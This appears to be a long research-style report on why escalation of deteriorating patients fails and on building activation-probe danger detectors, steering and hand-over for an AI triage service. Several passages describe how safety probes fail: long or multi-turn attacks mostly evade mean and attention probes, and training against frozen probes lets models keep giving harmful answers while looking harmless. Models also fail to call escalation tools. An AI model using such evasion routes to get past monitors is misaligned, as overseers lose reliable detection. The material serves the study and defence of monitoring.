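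Both studies started from calls that staff eventually made, so they leave out patients for whom nobody called. The results look much worse when a study starts from the charts. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* (Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2023) audited 10,383 patient-days on 36 Australian wards. Readings on 2,680 of those days required a call, but staff had recorded the correct call on only 27% of those 2,680 days.

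Compliance also depended heavily on which vital sign was abnormal. At the lower of two alert levels, staff were supposed to call the ward's own doctors and senior nurses. They did so for 68% of high temperatures but 7% of cases of reduced consciousness. Nurses already had colour-coded charts showing which response each reading required. Half of the wards also had colleagues appointed to promote better measurement and escalation, but these wards did no better than the others after 6 or 12 months.

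Nurses sometimes responded themselves even when there was no call. At the higher alert level, they had recorded at least one intervention, such as adjusting oxygen or repeating the readings, on 64% of patient-days. An auditor who counted only calls would have missed these interventions.

### Whether delay causes the deaths

According to the textbook chapter *The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (2025), the higher risk of death after late calls implies that rapid response systems save lives. The data do not establish this, because patients with late calls differ from other patients in ways that also affect survival.

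Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2015) analysed 3,135 emergency calls in 23 hospitals in *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality*. Almost a third of the calls came more than 15 minutes after staff had recorded the abnormal signs, and the adjusted odds of death were 1.79 times as high after these calls as after prompt ones. Delays were more common at night, in patients over 75 and in those with low blood pressure or falling consciousness. Old age and low blood pressure can each raise the risk of death even when help is prompt, and adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The data came from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to introduce response teams or carry on as before, but the delays were not randomly assigned.

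Staff may also hesitate to call the team because some patients are close to death. In the Portuguese study, doctors decided to limit treatment after 14% of late calls and 7% of other calls, although this difference could be due to chance.

Studying only patients who eventually had a call creates a further bias. Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria and nobody calls promptly. Seventy recover by themselves, 30 get worse until someone calls, and 15 of those 30 die. A study of calls would report 50% mortality after delay, although only 15% of the original 100 patients died. The Melbourne survey suggests that such recoveries are common.

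Bias can also hide the harm of delay. When a patient's heart stops without any recorded warning, the immediate call counts as prompt, but the patient often dies anyway. Such arrests made up 65 of the 222 prompt calls in the Portuguese study and would have raised mortality in the group with no delay.

The length of the delay provides somewhat better evidence. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,068 calls in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* and found that each extra hour of delay was associated with 3% higher adjusted odds of death within 30 days. We would expect a steady increase if delay does harm, but illnesses that are hard to recognise could also produce one. Mitchell, Neefe and colleagues (2022) described the effect of early calls on outcomes as unclear in *Association of time to rapid response team activation with patient outcomes*.

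Hospitals still have good reason to reduce delays, since some of these patients need urgent treatment. But nobody can use the difference in mortality to calculate how many lives faster calls would save. An AI service that compares quick and slow responses to its alerts will face the same problem. If reviewers open the most alarming cases first, the patients they reach quickest may have the worst outcomes.

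### Why nurses hold back, and what carries over to AI

A nurse can see the signs and still hesitate to call for help. In interviews for *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025), six nurses at a teaching hospital in Ontario said they feared that colleagues would judge their skills if a call proved unnecessary, and they did not want to disturb a team that might be busy with someone sicker. When the patient's own doctors said they had the situation under control, calling the team felt like going behind their backs. Some nurses were also unsure which kind of call to make, and a few had been told off for choosing the wrong one. Nurses found it easier to call when the team had supported them before.

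Interviews with six people from one hospital can't show how common these reasons are. The interviewer also worked on the hospital's response team, and three of the six knew this. Other research supports parts of their account. Ede and colleagues reviewed 24 interview and observation studies and found that heavy workloads and short staffing made it harder to notice and escalate deterioration. Early-warning scores helped staff persuade colleagues who didn't know them personally, but staff found it harder to get help for a patient who worried them but scored below the threshold.

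Fear was not the main explanation in Melbourne, where 13% of staff expected a negative or hostile reaction from nurses and 27% from doctors. A lack of medical knowledge is also unlikely to explain most delays, since doctors' calls in Porto Alegre were late more often than nurses' (29% against 18%). That would fit the most common answer in Melbourne, because a doctor may be more confident of managing the patient without help.

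These findings apply most directly to the people who receive an AI system's alerts. A reviewer may assume that a colleague is handling the case, or hesitate to wake a senior doctor over a possible false alarm. Training and a friendly response to unnecessary calls might help reviewers, as they might help nurses.

The nurses held back for social reasons that they could describe, but those reasons don't explain why a model gives a reassuring answer. A probe reading is not a worry and may have no bearing on the model's answer. The Melbourne percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often models "know" about a danger and stay silent. Asking the model for its reasons produces more generated text, which may not reveal what caused the first answer.

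AI failures are easier to investigate in one respect, because software can store the probe's score for every message, including those nobody acts on. A nurse's worry may leave no record unless it leads to a call or a note.

### Locating the break in an AI system

*Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?* (Marshall, Kitto and colleagues, 2011), the published protocol for the Melbourne study, sets out where a call might fail. Staff have to take and chart the vital signs, understand that the readings meet the criteria and anticipate what may happen next. Even then, relations between colleagues or ward habits may stop them from calling. For an AI system, the chain can similarly break in four places, shown here with the case of the pregnant woman.

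| Where the chain breaks | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is absent from the input | She mentions only a headache | Physicians read exactly what the model received and cannot identify the emergency | Ask about warning signs or obtain the missing records |
| The danger is present but not registered | She reports flashing spots, but the probe score is low | Physicians see the danger; change the warning sign and check whether the score moves | Retrain the probe, add a detector that reads the text or use a stronger model |
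| The danger is registered but not in the answer | The score is 0.95, but the answer recommends a routine appointment | Physicians judge repeated answers inadequate while the score stays above the threshold | Hand the case on, or correct the model |
| The danger is in the answer or an alert, but nobody acts | The answer tells her to go to hospital and she stays at home, or the alert goes unread | Trace the times of each step and send invented emergencies through the system | Make a named person responsible for responding within a set time |

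**Testing the input.** The physicians need the exact text that reached the model, because software may have shortened a long conversation or left out an attachment. They should not know what happened to the patient, since hindsight makes warning signs look obvious. If they can't identify the emergency, the team can add the missing symptom and run the message again. If the new answer recommends urgent care, the model could probably have handled the danger had the message included that symptom. No probe can recover a symptom the woman never mentioned. Physicians may still decide that any headache late in pregnancy calls for questions about vision and swelling, in which case the service failed by not asking.

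**Testing whether the model registered the danger.** A low probe score can mean that the activations contain little usable information about the danger, or that the probe failed to detect it. To test the probe, the team can change only "flashing spots" to "tired eyes" in the message. If the score barely changes, the probe is insensitive to that sign. The team can also ask the model, in a separate session, to list any warning signs in the original message. If it names the flashing spots and connects them with pre-eclampsia, it can recognise the danger at least when prompted, and a probe trained on more such cases may work. However, the question changes the activations, so a good reply does not prove that the danger was readable the first time. If the model misses the danger and new probes at several layers also fail, a stronger model or a separate text classifier is a better choice.

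**Testing the answer.** A high probe score with an inadequate answer suggests the knowledge-action gap that Basu and colleagues reported, subject to the checks on scoring and misleading cues already described. Matched harmless messages are especially useful for these checks. If "I have had no flashing spots" also scores 0.95, the probe may be detecting the words rather than the danger, and the team should investigate that before attributing the failure to the answer step.

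The system should record when it sent an alert, when a reviewer opened it, when someone reached the patient and when the patient received care, because a reviewer can open an alert without helping. An unopened alert may be harmless if a nurse has already phoned the patient, so the record should also include help that arrived by other routes. Before real patients depend on the system, unannounced drills with invented emergencies show how long each step takes. Staff should agree to these drills in advance.

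The chain can break in several places in a single case. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes a hospital where staff followed the whole escalation protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events. Monitoring was late in 81% of the cases, so even a perfect response to each recorded score would have come late for many patients. Investigators should therefore classify each AI case by its earliest break but still test the later steps.

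Suppose a clinic finds 65 dangerous messages in a month, of which 15 led to timely help. It files the other 50 by their earliest break:

| Earliest break | Cases |
|---|---|
| Absent from the input | 10 |
| Present but not registered | 5 |
| Registered but not in the answer | 15 |
| In the answer or an alert, but nobody acted | 20 |

A better probe could help with at most 5 of these cases. An escalation trigger based on the existing probe could catch the 15 cases that the answers mishandled, but those patients would still depend on the clinic's response. So far, only 15 of the 35 patients whose messages produced a warning (43%) have received timely help. If the clinic responded no better to the trigger's alerts, the trigger would help in about 6 of the 15 mishandled cases. Repairing the clinic's response first could help up to 20 patients and would make a later trigger more useful.

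## Choosing between correcting the model and handing the case on

In the clinic's monthly count, 15 dangerous messages had a high probe score and an inadequate answer. The clinic has four ways to deal with such cases:

- **Steer the model.** Software changes the activations while the model runs so that a different answer comes out. The model's weights stay the same.
- **Retrain the model.** Developers change the weights so that later answers to similar messages improve.
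- **Give the model an escalation tool.** The model can write a command that sends the case to a person, but it may also answer without doing so.
- **Let an outside detector hand the case on.** Software sends the case to a responder whenever the probe's score crosses the threshold, whatever the model writes.

### Four steering methods on the triage cases

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the triage misses with four steering methods. For each, they counted how many missed hazards the steered model now caught and how many correct detections it lost.

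Concept steering used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1. For each message, the team chose the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards, and overwrote those strengths. The setting that the paper ranks best switched these concepts off, which fixed 20% of the misses but broke 53% of the correct detections. Switching off random concepts did about as well, which suggests that any disturbance would have had a similar effect. Before steering, 99.92% of concept strengths were already below 0.01, so the concepts probably had little influence on the answer.

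Basu and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder steering on Qwen 2.5 7B. The autoencoder recoded the activations at layer 14 into 16,384 features, of which 3,695 were associated with hazards. The team held the top 20 of these at their average level in cases where the model correctly detected a hazard, or at twice that level, and no detection changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But steering random features had no effect either, and the team reports no edit of this kind that changed an answer, so a fault in the steering code could also explain these results.

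**Activation patching** and the **separator vector** also used Qwen. Both start from the average activations of the 65 detected hazards, subtract the average for the 79 missed ones and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction d, and the software adds a multiple of it at the last token:

new h = h + strength × d

Patching did this at layer 22 and the separator vector did it at layer 23, so they are nearly the same experiment. Their similar results do not count as independent confirmation.

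| Method and strength | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
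| Separator vector, 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

At strength 5 the separator vector gained 10 cases while a random direction lost 6, so the choice of direction probably mattered. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at strength 10, the strength that produced the best result.

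### How the best steering result compares with a hand-over

The separator vector raised detection from 65 to 80 (56%) of 144 hazards. The probe flagged at least 129 of the same 144, although differences between the two sources of cases may have raised that count.

Even the gain of 15 is uncertain. The model chose words with some randomness in its original answers, but always chose the most likely token in the patching and separator-vector runs. Basu and colleagues report no unsteered run without that randomness. Some answers would have changed without any steering, which may be why fixes and breaks were equal at strength 1, even for a random direction. The difference in settings is a less convincing explanation for a net gain of 15. The team also tested the steering on the same hazards it used to compute the direction, so the gain might be smaller on new cases.

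The keyword scoring raises a further doubt, because refining the list had added 40 detections without any steering. The steering direction came from the original labels, so it may partly push the model towards phrases on the original list. The paper also does not report how many of the 256 harmless messages the steered model flagged. Pushing the model towards urgent advice could easily have raised that number.

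Handing cases on can do better than this even if the clinic responds slowly. On the original scoring, the probe must have flagged at least 64 of the 79 hazards that the answers missed. If staff reached only a quarter of those 64 patients in time, 16 would benefit. Unlike steering, handing cases on takes staff time, because someone would have to read the flagged messages, which numbered between 129 and 159 out of 400.

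These results come from two small models, and each edit to Qwen changed only one layer. Steering may still work in larger models or with edits at several layers.

### Why pushing on a danger signal may not change the answer

A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score but does not necessarily change the model's answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model often made up an answer.

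The team built one direction that detects invented names and another that makes the model decline to answer. The angle between them was about 83 degrees (cosine 0.12), so pushing the activations 10 units along the detection direction moves them only about 1.2 units along the refusal direction. Pushing along the detection direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Pushing along a second detection direction, computed from average activations, increased fabrication.

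Output format behaved differently. A single direction showed whether the model would wrap its output in code marks, and adding that direction removed the marks in every test. A developer can't use the angle to tell in advance whether a behaviour is steerable, since Galeone and colleagues found similar angles for steerable and unsteerable behaviours when they measured them in the same way. The only way to find out is to steer the model and check its answers.

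Cheng and colleagues found the same separation in tool use. In the late layers, at the last token before the reply, the direction for needing a tool was nearly perpendicular to the direction for calling one, including in a model with 70 billion parameters. Steering along the calling direction corrected 66% to 100% of wrong decisions, depending on the model and task. But the researchers already knew which decisions were wrong and which way to steer, and they steered only those cases. A working system would need a detector to supply that information.

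Some actions are harder to steer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a targeted push and a random push of the same size each produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases. The researchers tried only some layers and directions, and they warn against concluding that the signal plays no causal role.

### Where correction has worked

The best steering result on a language model concerns medical questions and stubborn users. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, gave models a patient record and a question about it. A scripted user then insisted on a false answer in four increasingly forceful messages. Detectors scored each message from 0 to 1 for false claims and for pressure, and each score scaled its own edit:

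new h = h + strength × score × direction

An ordinary question therefore received almost no steering. The unsteered MedGemma 1.5 4B gave in during 570 of 600 such conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48.

Several differences from the triage experiment may explain the success. The directions came from pairs of texts with the same record and question but opposite endings, while the separator vector compared messages from different patients. The team also kept only the parts of the model whose removal affected the behaviour. And the task was easier, because the model normally began with the right answer and only had to keep it, whereas a triage model that starts with false reassurance would have to change its answer. Steering may also make a model too resistant to correction.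 In 2 of 100 tests that asked it to correct a planted error, the steered MedGemma rejected information that the record supported.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected the planned paths of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that registered obstacles but often failed to avoid them. A probe of the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether an obstacle stood in the road. Yet at simulated sites kept out of the probe's training, 65.0% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. The model builds each path from noise in small steps, and at each step the researchers' software nudged the path away from continuing beyond a safe stopping point. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 11.7% when the software read the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's activations, and to 6.0% when it used exact positions.

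This worked because a formula can express the right response, which is to stop before a given point. No such formula exists for replying to a patient, although a fixed message telling her to go to hospital comes close.

The automatic version failed in a second simulator whose images looked different. Its detector could no longer tell hazardous scenes from safe ones. After retraining on the new images, it could find vehicles but had more trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one. This fault would also mislead a hand-over system, but a reviewer could dismiss a false alarm, whereas automatic correction would brake.

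### Retraining with probe scores

A developer can also use probe scores as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models wrote answers, probes scored the activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and training changed the weights to lower those scores. When the probes stayed fixed, the activations soon shifted to what the probes classified as harmless, but the models still gave harmful answers. Updating the probes throughout training worked much better. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Retraining also balanced safety and usefulness better than steering did in a separate comparison on harmful requests.

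The training signal does not specify a good answer. After training, one model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Other answers were empty or garbled, and explicit refusals made up at most 1%. Triage has a more basic problem. The danger is in the patient's message, so training that lowered the danger score would remove the warning and leave the patient no safer. The reward has to depend on whether the answer is adequate.

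*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) came closer to this. One set of probes found claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably made up. Another set scored the model's attempts to withdraw or correct them, and training rewarded the good attempts. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the retrained model writing by itself. Another 35 came because inserting the corrections into the text made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. So most of the benefit required the detection probes to keep running after training, and they caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims.

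Neither study trained a model to act on clinical danger, so their results are a reason to try retraining on triage but don't show how many cases a retrained model would still miss.

### Escalation tools that the model may decline to call

As a compromise, a developer can give the model an escalation tool, such as a "send to nurse" command, with instructions on when to use it. Because the command is part of the model's output, danger information that fails to influence the answer may also fail to influence the decision to call the tool. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, Llama-3.1-8B failed to call the calculator on 74% of the problems for which it needed one.

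Tests of escalation to a person have found failures similar to those in calling a calculator, though the two tasks differ. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) used 400 simulated episodes in which information might be missing, out of date or contradictory. Models that were accurate on episodes without these problems often failed to escalate the rest. Some answered despite a contradiction, and others hedged when they should have handed the case on. Prompt instructions about uncertainty sometimes made the problem worse.

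Choosing a larger model does not reliably fix poor escalation. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) had models choose between carrying out their own decision, at a cost if it was wrong, and paying for a person's time. How readily they escalated varied even within a model family, and neither size nor architecture explained the differences. The study concludes that reliable escalation requires training models to reason about uncertainty and costs.

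If a model hands cases on when its confidence is low, confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a small coding model that could pass tasks to a larger one when its confidence was low. As the share of confidently wrong cases grew, the small model passed on fewer tasks. Likewise, a triage model that rates a headache as harmless with high confidence may not call a nurse.

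The tool can still be useful as a second route, since the model may ask for help with a case that the probe misses. To measure its value, developers should count the calls made in cases where the model's own answer is inadequate. Suppose the model calls a nurse for 50 of 100 dangerous messages, but already gives sound advice on 45 of those. The tool then adds protection for only five patients. Unnecessary calls matter too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives models a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. It scores both the share of obstacles that their questions resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant, so a model can't score well by asking about everything.

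### When to correct and when to hand over

Correction is enough when all of these conditions hold:

1. **Better output solves the problem.** A correct calculation does, but a patient who needs an examination or a phone call requires more than text.
2. **Developers can specify the right output.** "Stop before the obstacle" is specific enough to enforce. "Respond appropriately to this symptom" is not.
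3. **The correction works on new cases.** The test should include harmless cases and answers that were right beforehand, and should run in the setting where people will use the system.
4. **The remaining failures are tolerable.** If a correction reduces mishandled emergencies from 40 a month to 10, ten patients still receive bad advice and nobody has been told to look for them.

If any condition fails, an outside detector should hand the case on without waiting for the model to agree. The pregnant woman's case fails the first condition, because even a perfect answer may leave her at home without transport.

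The clinic can also improve the answer while it hands the case on. The simplest way is to have the software show a fixed message when the score crosses the threshold. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, recommends something similar. The model was trained to point people in crisis to a helpline, but the paper advises that applications should display crisis resources themselves. If the clinic also steers the model, it should read the probe at a layer before the edit, so that steering can't alter the score. After retraining the model, it should test the probe again and refit it if necessary. The clinic should hand the case on even if the answer looks better, because the best steering run on the triage cases still lost 4 correct detections.

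## Building the danger detector

Building an outside detector starts with a written definition of the danger.

### Defining the danger and collecting cases

For the clinic, a message might count as dangerous if a physician who read it would want someone to contact the patient the same day. Two physicians should label a trial batch separately, because their disagreements show where the definition is unclear, and a detector can't be reliably right about cases its labellers dispute. When McKenzie and colleagues checked their "high-stakes" labels this way, pairs of reviewers agreed on 78% of the messages, but on only 58% in a set where the answer often depended on cultural knowledge.

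Real messages are the best training material, but few of them are dangerous. If 1 in 100 is, staff have to read about 10,000 to find 100. McKenzie and colleagues instead trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people. It then turned each pair into two messages that were as alike as possible. Simply asking for high-stakes and low-stakes messages had produced text whose labels could be guessed from particular words. The new method reduced this problem, but a classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly.

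Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used stricter pairs. The two texts in each pair differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't separate them by topic or tone. One pair contains a request about printing "twenty pound notes" at home and a harmless one about printing "stage money". The clinic could pair "my blood pressure is 165 over 112" with "my blood pressure is 115 over 72" in otherwise identical messages about late pregnancy.

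The number of examples needed depends on the danger. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on four of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets. Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 when the instructions for writing the conversations described the expected traffic. Including that description raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.11.

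Eighty examples were enough because a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked on the others, with an AUROC of 0.98. For probes that detected whether a model had followed the user's instructions, the AUROC was 0.80, and they needed several hundred examples. The clinic can run the same test by training a probe on pregnancy emergencies alone and testing it on overdoses. If the probe does badly, every kind of emergency needs its own examples.

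Wu and Wei's stricter pairs required far more labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC and found that it falls roughly as

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀/(D + D₀)

D is the number of labels, the floor is the probe's lowest achievable error on that model, and D₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from guessing to the floor. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 240 for the largest. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 for the largest model, compared with a floor of about 0.06. A clinic that has to recognize emergencies from one number or one small word will probably need more than 80 examples.

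### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by comparing probes with cross-validation, as in the triage experiment. McKenzie and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then declined slowly, and they used layer 31.

A probe can also read every layer at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a probe at Anthropic, which detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's tests, performance declined as the probe read fewer layers. However, an all-layer probe has more weights to learn. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for a single-layer probe. Wu and Wei found that a single-layer probe reading the last token needed fewer labels to approach its best performance, but an all-layer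 probe overtook it once labels were plentiful. A clinic with a few hundred labelled messages should therefore start with one layer.

### Combining the token scores

A probe can score each token separately as s_t = w·h_t + b, where h_t is the vector of activations at token t. The builder then needs a rule for combining the T token scores into one score for the message.

| Method | Message score before the sigmoid | What it suits |
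|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T)/T | Short messages in which the whole text matters |
| Maximum | the largest s_t | A single telling word, if stray false alarms are tolerable |
| Last token | s_T | Small label budgets, or a prompt that ends with a question about danger |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over k neighbouring tokens | A dangerous sentence inside a long text |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ_u exp(s_u/φ) | Signs spread unevenly through the message |
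| Attention | Σ a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u) | Words whose importance depends on context |

In the softmax method, high-scoring tokens receive more weight. A small φ makes the result resemble the maximum, and a large φ makes it resemble the mean. The attention method learns one list of weights, q, to determine how much each token counts, and another, v, to determine how dangerous it looks. "Jammer" might score as dangerous but count for little compared with "research purposes".

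Suppose the pregnant woman's message has 100 tokens. Ten neighbouring tokens about her flashing spots score 4 each, and the other 90 score −1. The mean is −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.38. If she pastes in 900 more tokens of appointment history that score −1, the mean drops to −0.95 and the sigmoid gives 0.28. In both cases, the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens is 4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98. But if one word in a harmless 100-token message scores 4, perhaps "emergency" in "emergency exit", and the rest score −1, using the highest single-token score raises a false alarm, while the highest ten-token average is only −0.5.

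McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and mean probes, which performed similarly. Their last-token probe did consistently poorly. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the last token more useful by adding a question about harmful content after the user's text. A probe on that token performed about as well as one using the maximum of a moving average, but the question required extra computation. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest text classifier they tested, because a dangerous passage can be a tiny part of a long input.

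### Training and adapting the probe

The builder divides the cases into three groups, for fitting the detector, making design choices and running the final test. Rewordings of the same message belong in the same group, because otherwise the final test partly measures memorization.

Training starts from random weights, so repeated runs can give different probes. In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and picked the run with the lowest error on validation data. Picking the best run typically lowered their weighted test error by 0.003. Replacing a simple mean probe with the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025, so builders gain more from comparing designs than from repeating runs.

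A probe trained on synthetic text usually improves with further training on examples from the setting where it will be used. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe this further training, with half of the examples high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved its average AUROC, and with more it outperformed their best LLM monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic training still helped when they had 256 of these examples.

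Of the 32 examples, 16 have to be dangerous, and staff at the clinic would need to read about 1,600 random messages to find them. Reading only the messages that the probe scores highly would be faster, but it would leave out the emergencies that the probe misses, which are the most useful for training.

The test should use the same software and hardware settings as the live service. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing batch size and numerical precision hardly affected overall accuracy but changed two to nine times as many individual verdicts as the accuracy figures suggested. Retraining the model or giving it hostile input can also change what a probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that rechecking the false-positive rate on trusted harmless prompts catches most damaging updates.

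### How well a synthetic-data probe works on outside text

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside data sets: chatbot conversations, exchanges in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged about 0.92 on the outside sets.

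The attention probe performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, while using about a millionth of the compute. It needs roughly 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters. The comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user.

The results were weaker when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best LLM monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. They consider a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% reasonable for a first filter. That might suit a clinic whose second check is another model, but a physician doing that check would have to read 200 to 400 of every 1,000 harmless messages.

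Even these figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. GPT-4o rated each case's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded cases rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. Removing ambiguous cases makes the task easier for every detector, though not necessarily by the same amount. A case that mentions only a headache in late pregnancy might well have been discarded, but the clinic's detector will have to score it.

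The probe did worst on the mental health posts, where almost every LLM monitor beat it. It gave false alarms on short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on posts that mixed distress with polite or hopeful language. Humour or mild wording, such as "minor wound", could lower the score of a high-stakes message. A clinic that wants to catch suicidal messages should test for them separately rather than rely on good average performance.

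### Failures on long and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind found that a probe can fail badly when only the length of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then hid requests for cyberattacks inside very long prompts that were mostly code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to read and classify the text.

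| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention in a sliding window, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
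| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The mean and attention probes look acceptable on short attacks but miss nearly all long ones. Taking the maximum of a moving average fixes this but causes false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. That probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The sliding-window design handles length much better but still misses a quarter of attacks that develop over several turns. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute.

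A clinic's messages will be far shorter, but a patient may paste in a discharge letter or describe symptoms over a long chat. The team can copy Google's test by inserting the same warning sign at the start, middle and end of long harmless texts.

Changing the source of the data can be just as damaging. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate at spotting malicious requests on familiar data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The paper attributes this drop to superficial patterns in the training text. McKenzie and colleagues saw a much smaller drop, possibly in part because their training messages were varied. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalise widely. A clinic cannot predict from either result how well its own probe will work on patients' messages.

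### Sending cases to a second check

In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute screens every message and sends selected ones to a second check that uses more. The average compute per message is the probe's compute plus the second check's compute multiplied by the share of messages sent on. If the probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5% of messages, the cascade uses about a twentieth as much compute as running the second check on every message.

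McKenzie and colleagues ranked all cases by probe score, sent those nearest the median to an LLM monitor and averaged the two scores. They chose the median because they expected the probe to be least certain there. This approach usually gave better results for the same amount of compute, and it outperformed both the probe and the monitor alone except when the monitor was the strongest model.

The rule made sense because half of the test cases were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the two groups. In a real service, the median message is plainly harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the clinic's probe scores 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 198 harmless ones at 0.50 or above. The 100 messages nearest the median rank from about 451st to 550th and all score below 0.50, so none of the 8 emergencies the probe picked out would get the second check. McKenzie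 and colleagues say they would not recommend this routing in a deployed system.

Production systems route cases by fixed thresholds instead. Kramár and colleagues use two. Their system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those that score above the upper one, and has a language model judge the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their error measure penalises a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A clinic would want a weighting closer to the reverse, so it can't simply copy their thresholds.

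Anthropic's newer system has one routing threshold. The probe scores each conversation as the model writes, and any conversation that scores above the threshold goes to a text classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and their co-workers ran the system in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%. These figures show that the system takes little enough computation to be practical, but they do not measure the share of dangerous exchanges it missed.

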